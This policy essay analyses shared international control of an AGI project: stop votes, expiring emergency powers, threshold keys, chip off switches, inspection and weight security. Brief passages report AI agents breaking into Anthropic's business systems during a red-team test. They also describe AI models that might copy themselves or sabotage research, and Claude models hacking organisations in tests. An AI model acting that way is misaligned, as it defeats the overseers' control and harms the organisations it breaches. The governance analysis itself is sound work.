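A stop is usually easy to reverse, so it can require fewer votes than a release. But if any founder can stop a model alone, one nervous or spiteful government can interrupt everyone's work. Suppose that in any month each of the nine founders has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a model is dangerous. If there really is a danger, each has a 50% chance of recognising it in time. If they judge independently, the number of founders needed for a stop has these effects:

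| Founders needed to stop a model | Chance of a mistaken stop each month | Chance of stopping a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | 99.8% |
| Two | 7% | 98% |
| Three | 1% | 91% |
| Six | almost none | 25% |

With these numbers, requiring two founders is much better than requiring one, because it prevents most mistaken stops and still catches nearly every real danger. Requiring six, as for a major decision, would let three out of four dangers continue. A second opinion would help less in practice, because governments that share intelligence tend to make the same mistakes.

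Any founder could use the off switches in MacAskill's plan, and decrypting the weights would need two-thirds of the founders. But restarting a system is not among his major decisions, so the United States could order a restart the next morning, another founder could stop the system again, and this could go on for weeks. Making a restart a major decision would end the cycle. But one founder could then stop a harmless model and, with three others, keep it off for as long as they liked, so the stop needs a time limit.

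### Emergency powers that expire

Nine governments cannot hold a meeting every time an alarm goes off at two in the morning. They can appoint duty officers in advance and give them a narrow power to act. A workable set of rules might look like this:

1. Three officers, each from a different founding country, are on duty at all times. Any one of them can stop a model for 72 hours, and must give every founder the reasons in writing.
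2. Any two founders can extend the stop to 14 days while independent testers examine the model.
3. If the testers confirm the danger, the model stays off until a major decision allows it to restart.
4. If the testers find nothing, the stop ends unless four founders vote to renew it for another 14 days.

Blocking a release also takes four founders, so the last rule gives those four no new power over the project. If the founders deadlock, the testers' findings determine whether the model runs, so the testers should not depend on the United States or the company that built the model for their jobs.

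Officers should have no power to start anything. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a centralised project to plan for discovering an unacceptable risk, a threat of military action, a rival developing AGI, the theft of model weights and an internal power grab. A stop would help with an unacceptable risk and perhaps with a power grab, but in the other cases somebody will want to do something drastic. After a theft of weights, for example, a general might ask the project to use its best untested model to break into the thief's computers. Using the model this way should need the same votes as any other deployment, and the permission should lapse after a few days.

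An internal power grab is the hardest emergency to plan for, because the person in charge of the response may be the one attempting it. This is a good reason to appoint officers from several countries and to protect them from dismissal while a stop they ordered is in force.

An expiry date does little good if the person who holds the power can also renew it. American presidents can extend a national emergency each year by issuing a notice, and they have kept the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 in force for more than four decades. South Africa's constitution is stricter, limiting a state of emergency to 21 days unless the lower house of parliament extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60%, which makes it harder for an emergency to become permanent.

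The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's most advanced models had none of these limits, and no other institution had to approve it. The order led to the models' withdrawal from the market for twenty days (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Under the rules above, the government would have needed another founder's support after three days and, after two weeks, either confirmation of the danger or three more votes. If the threat was real, the government could have shown its allies the evidence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already require American developers to slow down, with almost no preparation.

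### How much time a delay buys

MacAskill worries that a joint project would make decisions slowly. How much harm a slow decision does depends on how much other work can continue in the meantime, as a recent delay at Anthropic illustrates. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

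Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Most of Anthropic's progress continues because its researchers can keep working with the models they already have.

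These views are compatible. A six-week delay can lose a company customers to a rival, even if it barely changes when the whole field reaches dangerous capabilities. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the time and computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

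Waiting before using a new model for AI research provides more time. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models, and Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. Estimates of the effect assume the wait applies to each new model while AI speeds up its own development.

| Delay | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
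|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days for each new model | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days for each new model | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for a 60-day wait) |

The first two columns of estimates come from Lifland. The last comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, who used the same group's model. They explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, but they conclude that his current proposals would not. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, regards 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models separated today's AI from the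 most dangerous kind, the waits would total only 84 days.

These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland would prefer a much longer slowdown that includes China. But if the figures are even roughly right, a joint project could spend six weeks arguing about a training run and lose only a few days of its lead, so the fear of slow decisions is a weak reason to leave training runs to one government. The same estimates also mean allies would gain little from a vote on training runs alone, since research would continue while they argued. To slow the project down, allies would need a say in how it used its models for research, which MacAskill's plan leaves to a simple majority.

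Under Amodei's proposal, each wait would begin automatically, without a vote. It would last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. In a joint project, two founders could be allowed to order a first extension, with more founders needed for each later one. If the founders deadlocked, the wait would end on schedule, so they would have to set its normal length carefully. They could agree on that length before they knew whose model it would delay.

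## Enforcing shared control with keys, off switches and inspection

A vote does not bind a member who can ignore it. Suppose the nine founders of MacAskill's project vote against deploying a new model, but its weights are in a data centre in Texas, where American engineers run the machines and American guards protect the building. A president could order the engineers to deploy the model anyway. The allies could protest, sue or stop paying, but that would take months. To enforce the vote the same day, they would have to hold something the engineers need, or be able to switch the machines off. They would also need to know what the machines were doing, because they could not respond to a deployment they didn't know about.

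### Splitting a key

Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can use it without a key, which is a long secret number. A threshold key is split among several holders, and a set number of them must combine their parts to recover it. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

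Suppose the secret is 7, the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. The line rises by 3 with each step to the right, so its height is 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. Japan receives the first point, Canada the second and Germany the third. Together, Canada and Germany can see that the line rises by 3 between their points, so they trace it back two steps from 13 and find 7. Japan alone cannot do this, because lines through its point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a single point gives no clue to the secret.

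A higher threshold requires a curve. Three points determine a parabola, and six determine a curve whose equation has six coefficients. For a 6-of-9 key, each founder receives a different point on such a curve. Any six founders can reconstruct the curve and recover the key from it, while five learn nothing about the key. The project would split only the short key and could keep the huge file of encrypted weights in one piece.

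The threshold should be high enough that a few members can't conspire to unlock the model, but low enough that a few absences don't lock everyone out. Suppose each founder is reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others. At least six of the nine are reachable 99.9% of the time, but all nine only 63%. A key that needed all nine would lock the project out of its own model for about 135 days a year, and losing one part would lock it out permanently.

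### Matching the keys to the votes

MacAskill's voting rule lets the United States block any major decision, but a 6-of-9 key works with any six of the nine founders. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States, so six of its allies could unlock weights that it had voted to keep locked.

The founders could solve this by giving the United States more parts. They could split the key into 12 parts, any nine of which recover it, and give four to the United States and one to each of the eight allies. The United States and any five allies would have the nine parts needed, while the United States and four allies would have only eight, as would all the allies together. The groups able to recover the key would then be exactly those that could win a major vote among the founders. But nobody could unlock the weights while the United States was unreachable, so the key would be available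 95% of the time instead of 99.9%, unless the American holders had deputies. If investors later gained enough votes to change which groups could win, the founders would have to make a new key.

The rules for using the key also have to distinguish major decisions, such as giving the weights to a defence ministry, from routine ones, such as loading the model onto another rack of chips. If every routine step needed nine parts, officials would soon approve requests without reading them. The founders could instead unlock the weights inside an approved data centre for a fixed period, and combine their parts again before anyone moved the weights elsewhere.

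### The British and American missile keys

Britain and the United States once shared control of nuclear missiles in a similar way. Between 1959 and 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles at bases in England, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. Preparing the missiles would have taken up to 57 hours if all the warheads had been stored at one base in Suffolk, so the two governments adopted a dual-key system instead. A British officer's key started the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead, which allowed a launch within 15 minutes.

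Neither government could launch a Thor missile without the other. The system was also fast, because both key holders worked beside the missile. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, crews readied 59 of the 60 missiles. An AI project could copy this arrangement by posting officers from several founding countries at each data centre.

But a missile is easier to lock than a model. A model can be copied, and it can keep running once someone has unlocked it, whereas each Thor launch needed both keys. The British key also covered only the missiles in Britain. The United States had other nuclear weapons it could use without Britain's agreement, just as it could run any model it had trained outside a joint project.

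### What a key cannot protect

A computer has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and a popular model runs all the time. Once the weights are decrypted, their protection depends on the machines and the people who operate them. Many new AI chips offer confidential computing, which isolates data from the owner of the machine. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers this probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. A threshold key therefore protects stored weights much better than weights in use.

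An engineer might also copy the weights before the founders encrypt them. The founders could then refuse to unlock the official file while the same model ran somewhere else. The project should therefore encrypt every saved version from the first day of training. Even then, the engineers would know how they built the model, and a government with enough chips could ask them to build another.

### Off switches

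Founders who cannot keep a model locked may still be able to stop it. Forethought wants off switches mainly in case the United States takes full control of the project's data centres after creating AGI. Building an off switch doesn't commit anyone to using it. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee described an off switch as the technical, institutional and legal ability to restrict AI if governments ever wanted to (openparliament.ca).

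The simplest off switch is a circuit breaker. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a data centre's operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. This works with existing equipment, as long as the people with authority to stop the system can reach the breaker.

Giving every founder a switch makes wrongful stops more likely. If each of nine governments can stop the system alone, and each has a 2% chance of doing so wrongly in any year, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is about 17% a year and 84% over a decade.

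A dead man's switch stops a machine unless someone keeps giving it permission to run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of them into every AI chip. Each would be a tiny circuit that controlled an essential operation and held an allowance of computing. The allowance would start at zero when the chip was turned on, rise when the circuit received a valid licence and fall with each operation. At zero, the circuit would block the operation it controlled, making the chip useless. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

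Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown place. The chip would hold only the information needed to check a licence, while the secret key for issuing licences would stay elsewhere. Several governments could share that secret as a threshold key. With the 12-part key described above, the chips would stop if the United States or any four allies refused to renew the licence. Those are the same groups that can block a major decision.

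The chips cannot distinguish a refusal from a technical failure, so if renewal needed all nine founders, a computer failure in one ministry could stop the whole project. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore the connection or deliver a new licence by hand. But a dangerous model could then run for days after the founders refused to renew, so the project would also need circuit breakers for emergencies. It would need backups of the secret key as well, because losing every copy would permanently disable the chips.

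*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues that many threats do not justify a complete halt, which would interrupt other work on the same machines.

The 2026 paper proposes hardware that slows a chip gradually. Governments might be more willing to use a control that slowed a model's research than one that also cut off a hospital's access to the model.

### When the host country seizes the building

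*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares a data centre shared by several governments to an embassy, which the visiting country usually guards itself. But the host country can always seize the site by force, and the paper argues that any agreement must take this into account.

Spreading the data centres across countries limits how much computing power any one host can seize. If the project had a million chips, half of them on American soil as MacAskill proposes, the United States could seize 500,000 at once, but not the rest. The model's weights are harder to divide, because every site that runs the model by itself needs a complete copy. Using more countries therefore gives more governments the chance to seize a copy. The project could reduce this risk by running its most dangerous models at only two or three sites.

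Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept off switches in foreign hands. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. The effect on a president who seized the American sites would depend on where the allies' chips were. If the allies owned only the chips in their own countries, destroying them would leave the president all 500,000 chips in the United States. If they owned half the chips in every building, they could reduce that to 250,000, which would slow the training of new models but still be more than enough to run the existing one.

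Licences would be a stronger deterrent. A host that seized a building would get the chips but not the allies' parts of the licensing key, so the chips should stop working within days. The host might eventually defeat the mechanism, but it could not count on having a working data centre straight away.

### Who sets the rules for a chip

Chips could also enforce more detailed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip's use. The second processor could, for example, limit the size of a training run or confirm the chip's approximate location. The power to set these rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments. Early versions might be less secure and enforce only simple rules.

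The same chip could therefore be used to share control or to concentrate it. If only the US government could issue licences, every country that bought American chips would need its permission to keep using them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects many countries to reject such an arrangement as a threat to their sovereignty. By comparison, the IAEA inspects nuclear sites with the consent of their governments, but it cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would partly address this objection, though nobody has worked out the details.

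Governments would also have to trust the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a country can use such chips to enforce its own export controls even if nobody else trusts them. But treaty members would have to rule out hidden flaws by examining how companies design and make their best chips, and Harack and colleagues expect the companies to guard those secrets fiercely.

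Ansari cites an estimate that the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the chips would be common between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Until then, a joint project would have to rely on circuit breakers, guards and inspectors.

### Checking what a data centre is doing

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI hardware as of April 2026. The ones a treaty would need most are generally the least developed.

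| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspections, power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Counters inside chips, off switches inside chips, proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | A lock that prevents a training run until several parties approve it |

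The mathematics of threshold keys is decades old, so the last rating reflects practical gaps. Nobody has built a prototype that connects such a key to the start of a training run, or settled who should hold the parts and what should happen if a holder doesn't respond.

Inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspectors can count chips and compare them with sales records, but they cannot see what a chip is calculating. Belfield describes a rough check in which an auditor sends a puzzle to a randomly chosen chip that is supposed to be idle. If the answer comes back late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run, though the auditor cannot tell what the work is.

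Checking the content is harder, because a developer won't show its model to a rival government and an examiner may want to keep its tests secret. Harack describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a private-computing nonprofit. The participants inspected a program together, then ran it on data from each of them, and could see the results without seeing one another's data. For military secrets, Harack and colleagues would move the checks to a data centre in a neutral country, where both sides could examine the machines and control what went in and out.

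Members would also want to know that a developer had shown them all its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that takes a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but an auditor can later ask the operator to produce data that match it. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. A small team could probably build a demonstration device in a few months, but the design still needs testing. It also works only if someone makes sure the data centre has no other connection to the outside.

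Harack and colleagues conclude that members could already verify an agreement to pool resources, since a joint institution can open its records to all of them. They do not think governments could yet verify rules about what other countries compute in their own data centres, but expect this to be possible after about five years of serious effort. MacAskill's project would depend on both kinds of verification. Its members could check their own data centres from the start, but they could be much less sure that everyone else was obeying the ban on frontier training.

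### Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can visit only the data centres they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the weakest part of any agreement that relies on controlling chips. They count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest.

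Satellites can reliably spot data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, but smaller ones are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government had hidden it.

An H100 chip can perform about 400 trillion operations a second during training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach MacAskill's limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, while one with 100,000 would take less than ten months. If better algorithms forced the project to lower the limit to 10<sup>26</sup>, the smaller data centre could also reach it in less than ten months. Running a copy of an existing model takes far fewer chips than training one, so satellites would be little help in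 detecting this.

Governments can practise verification before they agree on a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using export controls as a trial, because the United States already has a reason to check where its chips go and what buyers do with them. Officials could inspect data centres by video and compare each buyer's declared use with its line of business, which are both fairly established methods. They could also audit how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, which would be new. A few years of these checks would show which methods worked before a joint project had to depend on them.

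## What sharing control does to security

Inspectors, key holders and embedded evaluators all need some access to a developer's secrets, and each is another person a spy could bribe or deceive. The added risk depends on what they receive. For example, a government can vote on a model's release without having a copy of the model.

### Votes, information, access and copies

Members of a joint project could share votes, information, access to a running model, or copies of its weights. The security risk generally rises steeply in that order.

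A spy would gain little from learning or buying one member's vote. A spy who learned how Canada planned to vote could not use that to build a model, and one who bought Canada's vote would still need other members' votes. But people who vote without information tend to approve whatever the developer recommends, so members need some information as well.

Some information is much more dangerous to share than the rest. A finding that a model can plan attacks on water systems reveals little about how to build the model, whereas a new training method could save a rival months of work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) warns that some methods fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Its main recommendation is compartmentalisation, meaning that each person learns only what their work requires. Allies who want to judge a release should therefore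 ask for test results but not for training methods.

Members with access to a running model send it questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on the project's machines. Most uses of a model need no more than this, according to RAND (2024), an American research institute, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. A slow connection helps, because the weights are enormous and the answers are short. If the weights filled two terabytes and the connection carried one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI against the most capable states, calls for building such a limit into the hardware. A member could still collect millions of answers and train an imitation on them, but the project could watch for this and close the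 account.

Copies of the weights are the most dangerous thing to share, and some have already leaked. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders. Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a model that Mistral had supplied.

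| What members receive | What a thief could do with it | Can the project take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Learn or influence one member's position | Yes, by changing the rules |
| Test results | Learn what the model can do | No |
| Training methods | Build a similar model sooner | No |
| Access to a running model | Misuse it or imitate it until someone notices | Mostly, by closing the account |
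| Copies of the weights | Run or alter the model without limits | No |

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) considers research secrets, such as training methods, much harder to secure than weights because they can be so short.

Many governments can share control of an AI system without many people having access to it. For example, nine governments could vote on whether to release a model after reading a report from 20 testers who had used it inside its data centre. None of the governments would have the weights. They would have to trust the testers, so each government might want to nominate a few.

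### Nine copies or nine parts of a key

Suppose a project has sites in nine countries, and each site has an independent 10% chance of having whatever it stores stolen. If every site stores a full copy of the weights, a thief needs to succeed at only one of them. The chance that all nine copies stay safe is 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 39%, so the chance that the weights are stolen is 61%.

If each site instead stores one part of a 6-of-9 threshold key, the thief has to rob at least six sites. There are 84 ways to choose six sites out of nine, so the chance of exactly six thefts is 84 × 0.1<sup>6</sup> × 0.9<sup>3</sup>. Adding the much smaller chances of seven, eight and nine thefts gives a total of about 0.006%, or one in 16,000. The 12-part key that gives the United States four parts would be slightly safer, with a 0.004% chance of theft, because the thief would need the American site and five others.

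These tiny figures rest on the unrealistic assumption that a theft at one site makes a theft at another no more likely. If all nine sites ran the same software to guard their parts, a single flaw could expose every part. A common supplier could deliver nine machines with the same hidden weakness. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists attacks through equipment, borrowed code and outside vendors, along with bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job candidates. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the key could try all of these against all nine countries at once.

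Even a small shared weakness can make theft far more likely than the original calculation suggests. If there is a 1% chance that one flaw exposes every part, the total chance of theft rises from 0.006% to just over 1%, more than 150 times as high. Adding key holders would then barely reduce the risk, but using different software and suppliers at different sites could reduce it a lot. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to the links between sites, which would each pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

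The 0.006% figure also applies only to the model in storage, because a thief who breaks into a data centre while the model is running there does not need any part of the key. If each site has a 10% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 10% when the model runs at one site, 19% at two, 27% at three and 61% at all nine. The risk of theft therefore depends far more on how many sites run the model than on how many governments vote on it.

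This conflicts with MacAskill's wish to spread the data centres across several countries to guard against an American takeover. The draft standard would require each group of machines that can read the weights to stay inside a single building, and large files to move between such groups only on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Training in one country would protect better against theft but leave the allies more exposed to the host country. A second site that could run the finished model would give them some protection, but in this example it would add another nine percentage points of risk.

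Off switches create a similar problem, because a saboteur who got control of any one of them could stop the project.

### How secure developers are now

RAND's 2024 report gave the field a common security scale with five levels, each defined by the attackers a developer could probably keep away from its model weights.

| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
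| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of those states |

*Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with 32 experts. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no company had reached Security Level 3 (SL3).

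Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that helps developers prepare for SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. She relied on her own judgement because the companies did not publish their levels.

Assessments from 2026 do not assign levels, but they suggest that developers still could not withstand a determined state. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that even leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against skilled insiders who work with foreign intelligence services. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, and concluded that states pose threats no single company can handle. Several of the authors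 work for companies that sell AI security, though RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To meet it, developers would have to disconnect their most sensitive network from the outside world, construct shielded buildings and use AI chips that protect data even if someone physically tampers with them. Chipmakers do not promise that protection for current commercial designs. The task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. A joint project that began in 2027 with existing data centres would therefore be vulnerable to a capable state's best spies for its first years.

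### Two breaches in October 2026

Two recent cases involved information rather than weights. In one, the security start-up Cathedral tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that lets outside researchers look for flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that Cathedral's AI agents found ways into Anthropic's business systems in that time. They got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

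Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never reached customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. It also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity, and the company cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, while Cathedral says it took as little data as possible. Both companies have a commercial interest in their own accounts, since Cathedral sells protection and Anthropic needs customers to trust its models.

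Internal messages can matter more than they seem to because engineers describe training methods in them, though nobody has shown that these messages did so. But if nine governments circulated a joint project's minutes, the minutes would be stored in nine sets of office software, any of which might have a similar flaw.

In the other case, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes a device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI found it on 30 September and installed a camera, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television, according to the FBI. He had no permission to use the room.

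OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does not explain what he wanted to do with the recordings. Ifeng reported in November 2026 that he had pleaded not guilty.

These cases fit the idea that companies protect weights better than conversations, but they are weak evidence that the weights are safe. We know about them because Cathedral announced its success and OpenAI found the recorder. A state that had copied a model's weights would have strong reason to keep it secret.

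### Vetting people from nine countries

Each member of a joint project would want its own engineers, testers and guards to have access, and all of them would need vetting. The draft SL5 standard sorts staff into five levels. People at the lowest level get basic checks. Those at the highest are interviewed, as are people who know them, and they accept close monitoring and restrictions that continue after they leave. They work in pairs in the most sensitive areas. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest substitute for government clearance that companies can manage, but leave open whether it is strong enough.

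The number of people with access may matter more than their nationalities. Suppose one vetted person in 1,000 would steal the weights if they could do it alone. With 200 people, the chance of having at least one thief is 18%. If each of nine countries insisted on 200 people of its own, the total would be 1,800 and the chance would be 83%. Suppose instead that everyone works in a fixed pair and a theft needs both partners. The chance of having at least one pair who would both steal is 0.01% with 200 people and 0.09% with 1,800. As with the key, these figures are too optimistic, because a thief may recruit their partner.

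A rule that admitted only Americans would exclude the many technical staff at American developers who are not US citizens. Thiergart also considers the US clearance process too slow for the industry. Several governments working together might find it easier to vet foreign staff, since British officials, for example, can look into a British engineer's past more easily than an American company can. But each government would then depend on the others' checks.

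The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, relied on Britain's assurance that the physicist Klaus Fuchs was trustworthy, but he passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the same laboratory, did too, so a purely American project would also have leaked.

The Five Eyes alliance is a more encouraging precedent. It grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement on intercepted communications, and its five members have shared secrets ever since. Forethought cites this history as a reason to make them founders of a joint project. The members do not share everything. The United States, for example, marks some documents as not to be shared with any foreigners.

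The alliance has also had serious leaks. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold allied intelligence to Russia for more than four years before his arrest in 2012. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an American contractor, leaked many British as well as American documents. The alliance survived because most intelligence loses value with time and members could change their methods, but a stolen model would keep working. The project would also have to extend this trust to the four founders outside the alliance.

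The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, and kept the jets Turkey had already bought because they were still on American soil. A joint AI project could likewise withdraw a member's access if the member had only an account on the model, but not if it had a copy of the weights.

Vetting does not protect against an AI model that tries to copy itself or sabotage research. The draft standard treats such a model as another kind of insider but does not yet include defences specific to that threat. Chowdhary notes that Claude models hacked real organisations in three incidents during Anthropic's tests. Adding human guards from more countries would not necessarily make this danger worse, and they might catch something one company's staff had missed.

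### How a joint project could improve security

Belfield ranks an allied project second for security, behind a purely national one but ahead of private companies. He reasons that governments can impose stricter rules on staff, buildings and computers than companies do. By his ranking, sharing control with allies would make AI development less secure than if one government ran it alone, but more secure than it is now.

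Governments also have resources that companies lack. Gekker and colleagues want them to share classified warnings about attacks, help with vetting and pay for protections that no company could justify to its investors. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop theft by a determined state without government help. This is a strong argument for involving governments but a weaker one for a joint project, because an intelligence agency could warn a private developer just as easily. Gekker and colleagues recommend such partnerships.

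A joint project could improve security by reducing the number of targets. If five companies each have a 10% chance of losing a frontier model, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. A single project that ran its model at two sites, with the same risk at each, would have a 19% chance. The risk at each site would probably rise because spies could focus on one project instead of five companies, but the overall chance of theft would stay lower than with five companies until the risk at each site passed 23%.

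The benefit disappears if the companies keep training rival models. Five companies and two project sites make seven targets, with a 52% chance of at least one theft. A joint project improves security in this way only if its members enforce the ban on rival training, which reduces competition. A theft from the only project could also be worse than a theft from one of five companies, because under MacAskill's plan the project's models would be well ahead of everyone else's.

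### Why excluded countries might steal

The risk of theft also depends on how much other countries want the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that no developer can plausibly keep a superpower out of its systems, and recommends defending mainly against terrorists and against insiders who believe that everyone should have the technology. If that is right, a project's best protection against China may be to give it less reason to steal. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted put deterrence first on their list of important priorities, ahead of any technical defence.

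Forethought proposes offering outside countries paid access and a share of the profits, partly to discourage them from stealing the model weights. Suppose a country would gain $100 billion from having its own copy of the weights, while lawful access is worth $80 billion. An attempted theft succeeds 20% of the time, and the members trace half of the failures to the country and cut off its access. Success gains the country only $20 billion beyond what it already had, while a traced failure costs it $80 billion, so it loses an average of $28 billion by trying. A country already shut out of the project has no access to lose, so it gains an average of $20 billion by trying.

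This reasoning works best for countries whose interest is mainly commercial. A government that expects its enemies to use AI against it would value paid access less, because the project could cut it off in a crisis, as the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The government might also want capabilities that the project refuses to sell. Promises not to violate its sovereignty would help only if it believed them.

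A rival might be tempted to sabotage a project even if its own models were equally good. Thiergart argues that once AI does most AI research, a delay of a few weeks could decide which country stays ahead, so each side would have more reason to damage the other's work. An agreement that let both sides see each other's progress might reduce the fear of falling behind. A project that openly tried to extend its lead over China would increase that fear, no matter how many democracies had a vote in running it.

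A joint project is most likely to improve security if it replaces most private frontier training, runs its best models at one or two well-guarded sites and gives excluded countries benefits they would be reluctant to lose. It is most likely to harm security if each member demands its own copy of the models and its own large staff, or if companies keep training rival models outside the project. Countries that want some control sooner could start with a veto over releases by existing developers. This would require votes and test results, but it would not require new copies of the weights or create a new monopoly for China to fear.

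## Who answers for shared decisions

A government that can veto a release shares responsibility for every release it allows. If nine governments approve a model and people die because of it, each can blame the other eight. Sharing control makes it harder for one person to abuse an AI system, but it can leave nobody accountable for a mistake.

### Accountability, transparency and participation

People are accountable for a decision if they have a duty to explain it to someone who can impose consequences, such as a fine or dismissal. The political scientist Mark Bovens set out a similar definition in 2007. Readers can apply this definition to a plan for shared control by asking who would have to explain a bad decision, to whom, and what they could lose.

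Transparency means outsiders can see what happened. A developer could publish every test result and still face no penalty for ignoring the bad ones. An intelligence chief who testifies to a closed committee of legislators tells the public almost nothing, but is accountable if the committee can cut the agency's budget.

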